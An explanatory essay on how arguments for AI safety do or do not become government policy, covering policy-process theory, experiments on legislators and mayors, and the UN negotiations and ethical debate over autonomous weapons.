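# Why arguments for AI safety often fail to move governments, and what has moved them

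## How an argument becomes policy, and where it can stop

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or people losing the ability to correct or stop a system. Researchers, campaigners, former officials and some companies that build AI have asked governments for measures ranging from a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets to tests of new models before release. Governments have often listened but less often acted, and they later reversed some of the steps they took.

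The cases that follow cover experiments on what legislators and city governments respond to; the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons; the Pentagon's approach to weapon reliability and its dispute with the AI company Anthropic; the 2022 US export controls on AI chips; the 2023 US executive order on AI and its repeal; California's vetoed and signed safety bills; the briefing of British parliamentarians on extinction risk; the US government's change of course after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos; and the warnings and voluntary accord of September 2026. Political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for such cases by studying older subjects, including health insurance, tobacco and the federal budget.

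### Attention, agreement, decision, execution

When campaigners say that an argument "worked", they can mean that officials paid attention to it, that officials agreed with it, that officials took a decision (a vote, a signature or a binding rule), or that an agency carried out the decision and later governments kept it. A minister who asks for a briefing on AI has paid attention to the subject, and one who leaves the briefing convinced that the danger is real has agreed, but neither has changed policy yet.

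Scholars long focused on how subjects get the government's attention. Signé (2026) reviews their work in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and reports a common complaint that the leading model explained how a subject reached the government's agenda but not why so many then went no further. In 2015, Herweg and colleagues proposed fixing this by splitting the process into two stages. In an "agenda window", advocates join a problem to a proposal. In a later "decision window", politicians fight over whether to adopt it, and party strength and veto powers begin to matter. Øvald, who revised the model in 2024, thinks even this version overstates what the agenda window produces, which is a commitment to do something but not yet a finished proposal.

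A policy can fail in execution even when nobody objects to it. In the 1960s the US government put years of effort and a good deal of money into an economic development programme in Oakland, California. Virtually everyone involved thought it wise, but it achieved almost nothing useful. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky wrote the classic study of the programme, *Implementation*. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of the book, they came to find it incredible that federal programmes are ever carried out.

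Governments can also reverse or revise a policy after adopting it. Colorado has repealed and replaced its landmark AI statute, and the European Union has amended its AI Act, so neither law as first passed can be counted as a permanent success. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists both changes in its references.

### Kingdon's policy windows

Most of this literature builds on or disputes a model from a 1984 book about the US federal government by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon thought that spotting problems, working out options and choosing between them went on separately and in any order, and he described them as three streams. He rejected the textbook sequence, in which a politician spots a problem, civil servants work out the options and the politician picks the best one.

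In the problem stream, officials notice a few of the many conditions they could treat as problems. In the policy stream, specialists (congressional staff, academics, budget analysts, interest groups) pass proposals around for years and "soften" them by cutting their cost, checking that they would work and finding out what colleagues and voters will accept. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood, which give officials a motive to act or take it away. A policy window opens briefly when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide.

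Attention can shift in days, but a workable proposal takes far longer to develop, so it has to exist before anybody asks for it. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) adds that most policy windows close before anyone has used them, and that officials may give a problem lasting attention only once they know a solution exists. Kingdon called the people who wait around government with a proposal in hand "policy entrepreneurs". Birkland's research, as summarised by Signé, shows that a crisis does not automatically open a window for them, and that much depends on how clear the causes and harms are and whether organised groups are ready to act.

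The idea of policy windows has since become an argument within AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which concerns rules for the most capable general-purpose models, warns that these windows "do not remain open indefinitely".

A weakness of Kingdon's model is that it fits almost any outcome, since one can say the streams met whenever a law passed and failed to meet whenever it didn't. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied the model between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and they worry that it remains a flexible metaphor. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, quote an assessment that its users share a vocabulary but not definitions. The model is useful as a checklist (did a proposal exist, and was anyone in power willing to adopt it?), but it is rather poor at explaining outcomes.

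### Long stability, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for decades, and then a few change drastically. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium and trace it partly to limited attention. A government can consider only a few subjects closely at once, so it leaves the rest to small communities of specialists who make small adjustments. Sometimes a single interest dominates such a community, and a simple, favourable public image of the subject protects its position, an arrangement Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had one while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse after opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage.

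Crime policy changed faster. The federal government had a modest role in it until the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, decline to say whether the press, the public or Congress started the change, because each reinforced the others.

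The evidence goes beyond single episodes. Across sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, yearly changes clustered near zero, with fewer moderate changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would predict. Hearings, newspaper coverage and newly introduced bills also change in jumps, but less so than laws and budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to friction, meaning that rules such as supermajority requirements hold back action until enough pressure builds, and then policy changes suddenly. If they are right, attention is easier to win than action, and an advocate can conclude little from several years without a result, either that the argument is failing or that success is near. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict the timing or outcome of the next sudden change.

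Institutional inertia also slows policy change. Organisations tend to keep existing rules and routines even when their members agree that change is needed. For example, an office may keep requiring a paper form that all its clerks consider useless, because nobody is responsible for abolishing it.

### Veto points

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a measure. *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut, 1990) shows how much veto points can matter by comparing health insurance in three countries. In 1929 the governments of Sweden, France and Switzerland only subsidised voluntary insurance. In all three, politicians later proposed similar reforms, and leading private doctors objected that these threatened their economic independence. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance and fee controls, and its hospital doctors were on state salaries. France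 had the insurance and the fee controls, while Swiss politicians were still trying to pass national insurance.

The three countries differed in where opponents could overturn the government's decisions. Swedish cabinets had reliable majorities in both chambers of parliament. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no stable majority, so doctors with allies in parliament could win concessions there. Swiss opponents could force a referendum. The doctors' strength does not explain the outcomes. Swedish doctors were the scarcest of the three groups, and more than nine in ten belonged to their association, but they lost the most.

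Some simple arithmetic shows how approvals add up. Suppose that five offices must each approve a measure, and that each does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five approve is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A measure can fail about two times in three even when every office that must approve it is well disposed. Pressman and Wildavsky did this kind of calculation for Oakland and, according to Contemporary Thinkers, found that the odds of success fall sharply with each added approval, even under near-ideal conditions.

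But real offices watch each other, so the calculation has to use the chance that each office approves given that the earlier ones have. If all five simply follow the president's known wishes, they approve or refuse together, and the chance that all five approve rises to 80%. If the first approval reassures the rest, so that each later office agrees with probability 0.95, the chance is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65%. Dependence can also lower the chance of approval. Suppose a measure has five possible drafts, each of which offends a different office. Each office would still approve 80% of the drafts, but no draft could get all five approvals.

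Persistence helps a good deal. If an office that refuses will look again, with the same 0.8 chance of saying yes, its overall chance of approving rises to 0.96, and the chance for all five rises to about 82%. (The 0.8 is an invented number. Real offices do not come with probabilities attached.)

The difficulty of passing a policy therefore depends less on how many players must approve it than on how far apart their preferences are. Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) explains that an extra player whose preferences lie between those of two existing players adds no obstacle, because any change those two prefer to the status quo also suits the one in the middle. Advocates can sometimes remove a player altogether. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a hostile French majority, the majority avoided his veto by passing the same texts through parliament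 as ordinary laws. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's power to block reforms through veto points depends on how stable the party system is.

### Why a valid argument may not be enough

In a town where cars speed past a school, a parent might say it is wrong to risk children's lives to save drivers two minutes. This is an ethical argument, which calls for action because something is wrong or violates a duty. A neighbour might point out that no existing rule lets the council slow the traffic, and ask for one. This is a governance argument, which calls for new rules or institutions because existing ones cannot manage a risk. Either of them could present a new crossing as a matter of child safety or of what accidents cost the town, and the aspect they put first is the frame. The messenger is the person who delivers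 the argument. Councillors may believe a traffic officer after ignoring a parent who used the same words.

The way an issue is framed affects how governments understand it. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which officials have at various times seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a private risk that adults may take, and as an epidemic. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI drew legislators' attention when people discussed economics but not when they discussed ethics. The study measured only attention, so it does not show that economic arguments win votes. Who makes an argument also matters because, as Cairney and Zahariadis point out, officials never have enough information to settle a question, so they decide whom to trust.

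An argument can be valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, and still not lead an official to act. The official may have competing duties. A defence minister, for example, can accept the moral case against autonomous weapons but also have a duty to protect the soldiers whom such weapons might spare. Or the official may doubt a premise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the costs of inaction extremely high if those who foresee the most extreme risks are right, but expresses uncertainty about whether they will be, so a governor could agree with the report and still wait.

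Often the argument contains no specific request. An official who agrees that "this technology could be catastrophic" has still not been told which power to use, or by when. Knaggård, another of the scholars in Signé's review, calls people who raise a problem without proposing a solution "problem brokers". They can be useful, but someone else then has to draft a solution.

A policy's losses may also fall on someone powerful. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) treats a policy's chance of adoption as dependent on who gains, who loses and by how much. It looks at how the drafters of ten environmental laws spread the losses, for instance by phasing in a rule. Large technology companies are difficult to impose losses on. Khanal and colleagues, whom Signé also reviews, describe them as "super policy entrepreneurs" who help to define the problem,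 offer their own products as the solution and pay for lobbying and research.

### Former officials as witnesses

Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from former officials who were involved. Because they know the outcome, they tend to remember the memo that seemed to matter and forget the many that did not. They also leave things out, partly because secrecy rules require it and partly because few people volunteer stories about meetings they were unprepared for. Some now advise AI companies, and their accounts may also serve as arguments for the policies their clients want.

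Such testimony may be the only evidence of why a particular meeting went as it did. It deserves more trust on what the witness saw than on why a whole government moved. Baumgartner and colleagues could not separate three causes in crime policy even with decades of data, so a former official who credits one briefing with changing a president's mind is claiming to know more than they did. Testimony is more credible when a dated document supports it or when the witness admits something against their own interest.

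People on the losing side of a policy fight seldom say they lost because they were wrong, though some probably did. An official may have turned a proposal down because the evidence of danger was thin at the time, or because the rule would have done little to reduce the danger. Terms like "windows", "friction" and "inertia" make this easy to miss, because they imply that whatever stopped a proposal was an obstacle, even when the proposal was bad. Kingdon himself insisted that the content of ideas matters in government and isn't just a cover for power. Tsebelis adds that whether stability is a fault depends on whether one likes the status quo, and is surprised at how often people forget this.

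Officials' later actions can help distinguish the two explanations. Those who objected to a particular flaw and then backed a version without it probably meant what they said, while those who found a new flaw in every version were probably not giving their real reason.

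## Experiments on what legislators and city governments respond to

Researchers can use experiments to test whether an argument moves officials, instead of relying on what former officials remember. They give the argument to a randomly chosen group of officials but not to others, and compare what the two groups do. If the groups are large enough, the argument is the most likely cause of any difference. Political scientists and economists have run such experiments on American state legislators and Brazilian mayors, and another team has traced what American cities did with the results of their own trials. None of these officials worked in national security, so how far the results apply to officials who do is a matter of judgement.

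### Emails about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on AI policy that covered every US state legislature. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with fact sheets. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one about technological competition and one about the ethical effects of AI, for a total of six emails.

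An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked through to the material, or registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one. In a later article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff add that this held in both parties, and that it surprised them, because so much official talk about AI concerned innovation. (The article puts the effect of stories at 30%.)

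These percentages are relative to the control group, and neither the paper's abstract nor the article gives the absolute rates. Anyone planning a campaign would want them. If 3 offices in 100 had responded to the control email, a 34% rise would bring the number to 4. If 30 had responded, it would bring the number to 40. (Both starting figures are invented.)

A click also shows only that someone opened the fact sheet. That person may have been an aide, and a legislator who opposed regulating AI had as much reason to open the fact sheet as one who favoured regulation. So advocates can conclude that leading with ethics does not lose them readers, but they cannot tell whether it affects votes.

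Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, although less-resourced ones presumably need outside information more. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI law were also more responsive.

Email trials on other subjects have had less consistent results. In a trial described in *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022), researchers wrote to legislators about childhood adversity and told one group what it cost public systems in their state. The figures raised engagement only among Democrats, so citing costs is not a reliable way to get Republicans' attention, at least on that subject. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* warns that legislators may find a story inauthentic when the sender is telling someone else's. But the think tank told someone else's story when it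 wrote about Robert Williams, and stories did well in that experiment.

The bipartisan response to the 2021 emails may be out of date, since they went out about a year before ChatGPT was released. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, uses a survey of state legislators and a case study, and reports that AI policy looked bipartisan early on but has since become more partisan.

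I would not expect the figures to hold for national security officials either.

 

Anyone can email a state legislator, and a webinar is an ordinary way for a legislator to learn about a new subject. Officials who work on military AI get much of their information from colleagues and classified reports, so they have less use for a think tank's introduction to the subject.

### Whether public concern reaches Congress

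*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), the study of social media and Congress that Signé reviews, is observational, because researchers can't assign opinions to the public. Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent in the same period. He then tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

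Members of Congress sent about 6.7 tweets on AI in an average week, and about 1.5 more (22%) when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher. When Schiff sorted the tweets by frame, the increase was 20% for innovation and the economy, 13% for ethics and 4% for international competition. Of these, only the 20% increase was statistically significant.

The data are too noisy to show that Congress ignores the public's ethical worries. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the gap between 20% and 13% could well be chance, and Schiff allows that the public may have some influence on ethics. His firmer finding is that the public had no special influence there, although supporters of public participation in AI policy had hoped it would.

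Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, even though the share among the public stayed below a tenth. Members of Congress may have picked the subject up from academics, campaigners or the press. People who tweet with #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, probably keener on the technology than most.

Other research on state legislators gives mixed evidence on how much public opinion matters to them. A field experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) found that most of them did not care about learning what the public thought. But *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (CSMaP, 2025), which summarises an observational study, reports that they do respond to constituents when choosing priorities, and most of all to politically engaged partisans.

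These findings all concern attention. The most relevant one for national security is that congressional tweets about competition with China barely tracked the public's. Schiff suggests that politicians may look to military and geopolitical experts on this subject instead. If he is right, public alarm about military AI will influence officials less than public interest in AI's economic effects.

### Briefings in a state capitol

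Clicking and tweeting take very little effort from a politician. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured whether legislators would put their names to a bill, which commits them in public. As a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators in an unnamed Southern state. He prepared short research reports on 16 bills about military veterans, picked four at random for each of 76 legislators, and went through those reports with each legislator in person. Each meeting took about 15 minutes, he recalls in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

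Zelizer's experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, giving 1,216 legislator-bill pairs, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6) is roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings he gave. The result is persuasive because the 912 pairs without a briefing served as a control group. The campaign group ControlAI, which briefed British parliamentarians on the risk of human extinction from AI, did not have one.

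Zelizer found almost the same effect for bills that reached the House floor, which every legislator would have heard of. This suggests the briefings did more than alert legislators to bills they didn't know about.

He also found that the briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same member's bills, and made little difference to those who seldom did.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected after Zelizer's briefings. The bill passed, and 93% of the legislators he had not briefed on it voted for it. Those he had briefed were about 17 percentage points less likely to do so, so the warning about the error seems to have still affected votes after the error was corrected. Zelizer takes this as a sign that legislators care whether a proposal is sound, though he cautions that it is a single bill, which he singled out afterwards.

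Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year and looked at legislators who shared an office suite. Over both years, a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points for the legislator who received it and by 3.5 points for an officemate who did not. When both had a briefing on the same bill, the increase was 11.8 points. The effect on officemates appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which fits an old observation that legislators ask a colleague for advice when they are about to vote. (In the podcast, Zelizer puts the indirect effect at about 60% of the direct one, against 79% in the dissertation.)

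The messenger also mattered. In the second year, a disabled veteran who lobbied for veterans' causes gave the same information to a separate group of legislators. He was a former legislative intern whom many of them knew, and he met nearly all of them face to face. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) found that his briefings had no detectable effect, while the caucus staffer's raised cosponsorship by about 4 points. The comparison is weak because the advocate had only 24 legislators and the staffer 29. But three more experiments, in which college lobbyists in a Northern state asked legislators to tweet their support for education funding, also found no effect. In the last of these, no legislators tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had emailed them.

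Cosponsorship is best understood as agreement, which was not always enough to advance a bill. Only 6 of the first 16 bills reached the House floor, and the others typically failed because of their cost. One of the failed bills would have stopped students in military training from losing a scholarship because of their extra courses. It was hard to object to, but it would have cost the state at least $200,000 a year.

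Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about a famous and divisive policy such as Obamacare. Much military AI policy is technical, like the veterans' bills, and few politicians have a settled view of it. Of the findings, the insider's advantage probably applies best to military AI, because defence officials have an extra reason to discount outsiders, who may not have seen the classified facts.

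### Mayors who could act on their own

Brazilian mayors can make many decisions that an American state legislator could only vote on. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with an association of Brazilian municipalities, the second of which tracked an argument through to a working policy.

In the first experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 officials, mostly mayors, tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. The officials could trade some of the tickets for the findings of a study of early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for studies with larger samples. Most then moved their own estimates towards the result, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

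In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained research showing that people pay more of their taxes when the government sends them a reminder letter. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were using such letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used them, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the average increase across all those invited was about 4 points.

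Governments chose this policy, carried it out and were still using it more than a year later. It was also a very easy policy to adopt, because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and inconvenience only people who are late with their taxes. Hjort and colleagues concede that the session may just have reminded mayors about tax collection, or that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well. They found no increase in another common tax measure, financial incentives for paying, which is evidence against the first possibility.

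Few AI safety proposals impose so little burden. A rule that companies must test new models before release imposes costs on firms that can afford lobbyists. A defence official can also seldom order a policy alone, as a mayor could order the letters. In the United States, the policy usually has to go through the interagency process, a series of meetings and clearances in which departments agree on a common position. The Brazilian result shows what good evidence can do when one person can act on it, so it probably overstates the effect the same evidence would have in Washington.

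### Cities and their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examined whether American cities act on evidence from their own trials. It followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. A typical trial tested whether a simpler letter got more people to pay an overdue fine. City staff had helped design the measures, and lawyers had already cleared them.

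Starting in 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department involved whether it had used the tested version since. In 20 of the 73 cases (27%), it had.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a measure. They adopted 30% of the measures that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had no benefit or did harm. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but there were so few trials that this rise could be due to chance. A panel of 118 forecasters, most of them researchers, had expected a much steeper rise, from 13% to 49%. Evidence mattered more once a city had decided to adopt something. In five of the six cases where a city had tested several versions and kept one, it kept the best.

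Whether the city was already sending the message predicted adoption far better. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when the trial had changed a letter or email they already sent, but in 6 of 52 cases (12%) when the trial had introduced a new one. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. The new messages that cities abandoned included two that had improved results by more than 20 percentage points.

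DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to institutional inertia. If a department already sends a letter every month, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes almost no extra work. When a trial of a new letter ends, nobody has the job of sending it, and in these cases the cities sent nothing.

The existing letters were not randomly assigned, so the gap could have other explanations. It was just as large between trials within the same city, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run departments both send more letters and adopt more improvements. It also appeared for online messages, so printing costs do not explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues cannot rule out that officials cared more about the subjects on which they were already writing to people. When they reanalysed the Brazilian data, they found that the research had more influence on municipalities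 that were already sending taxpayers something, though they note that another model could also explain this.

Years later, city staff offered 15 recollections of the results, and 14 were correct, so forgetting was not the main problem. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would most help them adopt measures that had worked. They ranked priority from their leaders above money, staff and training, and ranked stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful.

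The finding about routines seems the most likely of these to apply to national security officials, who also work through standing procedures and fixed budgets. It suggests that a question added to a ministry's existing safety review is more likely to last than a separate review that someone would have to set up and staff. A ministry's hierarchy may also help, because a minister can make a particular office responsible for a priority. But city lawyers and managers had approved all of these measures before the trials began, and most proposals on military AI have not yet received comparable approval.

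## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva need the agreement of 128 states, whereas a Brazilian mayor could adopt tax reminders without asking any other mayor. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which governments restrict weapons they consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Since 2014, campaigners have asked them for a binding ban or limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a week-long review conference, the member states agreed to work on a text for two more years, but did not agree that it would be binding.

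### How the subject reached Geneva

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and the Human Rights Council took up the subject the same year. CCW members held their first informal meeting of experts in 2014 and two more by 2016. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against a "military AI arms race", as Sauer (2016) recounts in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, belongs to one of the campaign's founding organisations.

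The campaigners won attention within about a year, but the later stages went slowly. States set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016. In 2019 they adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, and a review conference in 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* calls this timeline unprecedented. Weeks later, CCW members gave the expert group the more modest task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This let governments draft provisions without deciding whether to make them legally binding.

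### Human dignity

The moral case against autonomous weapons contains several arguments, and an official can accept one and reject the rest. Sharkey (2018) distinguishes three: that machines may be unable to obey the laws of war, that killing requires human judgement, and that the weapons may threaten global stability.

The dignity argument belongs to the second kind. Its first premise, from Immanuel Kant, is that nobody may treat a human being as a mere object. The second is that a machine programmed to kill treats its victim that way. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) cites Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who hold that giving a machine the "decision" to kill abandons the concept of dignity altogether. If both premises are true, such a weapon is wrong even when it makes no mistakes and its target is an enemy soldier.

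Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and a spokesperson for the campaign, explains the second premise in the Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). He argues that people may kill in war only because a human moral agent is defending someone against a threat. A machine is not a moral agent and does not understand the value of a life, so nobody can transfer that permission to it. Kahn (2022) sees much in favour of Asaro's position because its premises are intuitive and its policy implications are clear.

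In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, rejects the second premise. He cannot see why death by machine has less dignity than death at the hands of a soldier, who may be exhausted, angry or prejudiced. He also argues that humans still make the decision to kill, since they program and launch the weapon.

An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the individuals it will hit, yet few people call artillery an offence against dignity in itself. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody judged that particular target, at that moment, to be worth the deaths. This answer makes the argument more plausible, but it changes the conclusion to a rule about how much a person must know and decide before an attack, which a weapon with a good deal of autonomy might satisfy.

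The dignity argument is useful to campaigners because no weapons test could refute it and better technology does not weaken it. But because the argument does not rest on test results, campaigners have little evidence to show a defence ministry that does not share the intuition behind it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Another argument is that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible for some war crimes. Somebody must answer for an unlawful killing, but it is unfair to punish people for what they could not have foreseen. An operator who sends an autonomous weapon to search a wide area for hours cannot foresee everything it will do. Asaro adds that companies and engineers are also very hard to hold responsible, and that a state can plausibly deny having intended a crime.

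Hammes replies that investigators would look, as they do now, at the person who fired the weapon and the commander who gave the order. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, makes a similar point to Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He says American and international law already require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous system. A trained commander must decide that using it in a given place is lawful. When that condition holds, Horowitz finds the ethical objections "not that persuasive".

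His reply shows that autonomy does not, by definition, remove human responsibility. It is a weaker answer to the worry about fairness. A government can make commanders answerable for whatever their weapons do, but a court will hesitate to convict a commander of a war crime if the weapon did something that neither the commander nor its designers expected. This gap in accountability would be small for a missile that seeks one type of radar over a patch of sea, and much larger for a system hunting people in a city.

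Horowitz also assumes that armed forces follow the law. When Schneider pressed him on this, he answered that anyone who doubted it had a reason not to do business with the Pentagon, whatever the weapon. That is a fair answer to an American company choosing its customers, but it is less useful for a treaty, which is partly meant to restrain governments that others do not trust.

### The laws of war and the promise of precision

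Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Many campaigners argue that machines cannot make these judgements, so using autonomous weapons would be unlawful. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* defends a ban on legal and ethical grounds, and objects to people who want to reinterpret legal principles whenever these slow the race for new weapons.

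The premise about what machines cannot do may become false. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 paper by Elvira Rosert and Sauer, points out that condemning these weapons as indiscriminate implies that they become acceptable once they can tell civilians from combatants. It advises campaigners to put dignity first.

Advocates of autonomy go further and say that the machines will spare civilians. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that software does not get hungry, stressed or short of sleep, and that an uncrewed aircraft can circle for a long time before anyone has to decide. In 1998 and 1999 he commanded the force patrolling northern Iraq, where the Iraqi military placed air defences close to protected sites. He therefore had his pilots drop inert bombs, which were accurate enough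 to destroy a launcher without explosive.

Precise weapons have saved lives, but people chose the targets, and Asaro wants people to keep choosing them. He says that if engineers can build software that recognises civilians, armies should put it in every weapon as a safety catch that stops the gun from firing when a soldier aims at a civilian. The soldier would still decide whether to shoot at anyone else.

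Asaro also doubts that precise weapons reduce total harm. He says that when the US military moved from unguided to guided bombs, the cost of hitting a target fell about tenfold and its target lists grew tenfold. As an invented example, suppose a new weapon kills one civilian per strike where the old one killed five, but commanders order ten times as many strikes. Civilian deaths would double, from five to ten. Neither Asaro nor Deptula gives actual death totals, so the dispute remains open. Total deaths fall only if deaths per strike fall by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises, and better technology alone cannot guarantee that.

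Electronic warfare is the stronger military reason for removing the human. Ukrainian pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and Russian forces jam the signal. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can finish the last kilometre alone if the link fails, using a stored library of permitted targets. Asaro's safety catch does not help in that case, because the soldier has lost contact with the weapon.

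### Wars that nobody decided to start

Asaro's escalation argument applies even if the machines kill the right people. Two rival states might have automated defences along a shared border. If one system misread a movement and fired, the other could return fire, and the fighting could spread before any political leader had approved it. Neither government could be sure whether an order, a malfunction or a hacker had caused the first shot. Rivals also acquire such systems for fear of falling behind, which puts more borders at the same risk.

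The argument that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident appeals to self-interest, since no government wants such a war. States have taken up the argument in the UN General Assembly, where their 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), lists an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the concerns.

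Deptula accepts that the risk of an arms race or an unstable crisis is real, but thinks treaties are unlikely to reduce it. He expects Russia and China to ignore a ban, which would then bind only the states that keep their word and might tempt an aggressor. He prefers a strong deterrent, with confidence-building measures such as open testing. Hammes adds that attempts to prohibit effective weapons, going back to the medieval papacy's ban on crossbows, have only briefly slowed their spread.

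Horowitz is not very worried about a drone swarm going rogue, at least in American hands, because armed forces are cautious and want weapons that work. He worries more that senior leaders will trust AI tools too readily when they plan operations. If he is right, a treaty on weapons would miss the larger danger, because planning tools are not weapons.

Of the four arguments, this one gives governments the most reason to cooperate, but the evidence for it is hypothetical scenarios. Campaigners can't point to a war that autonomous weapons started. A defence official weighing a possible accident against Russia's current jamming of drones has some reason to give the jamming more weight.

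### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A ban also has to define which weapons it covers. Horowitz says that about 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. If too many arrive at once, the operator can switch it to a mode in which it finds and hits them by itself. The American Captor mine, which dates from 1979, launches a torpedo when its sensors detect a submarine. A pilot can also fire a missile towards a suspected radar, and the missile then finds the radar with no human control, even if that radar is on the roof of a school.

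A ban based on a broad definition would cover at least some of these weapons, which governments value because they protect crews and have mostly worked. Asaro says the campaign does not aim to ban missile defences, because they do not target people. That exempts the Phalanx but may not exempt the radar-seeking missile, because people operate radars.

Experts who agree on policy can still disagree about the label. The Harpy is an Israeli drone that searches an area for radar signals and dives at their source. Hammes calls it fully autonomous, while Horowitz classes missiles that find a radar after launch as semi-autonomous. The technical difference is small, since in both cases a human picks the area and the type of target, and the weapon picks the specific object.

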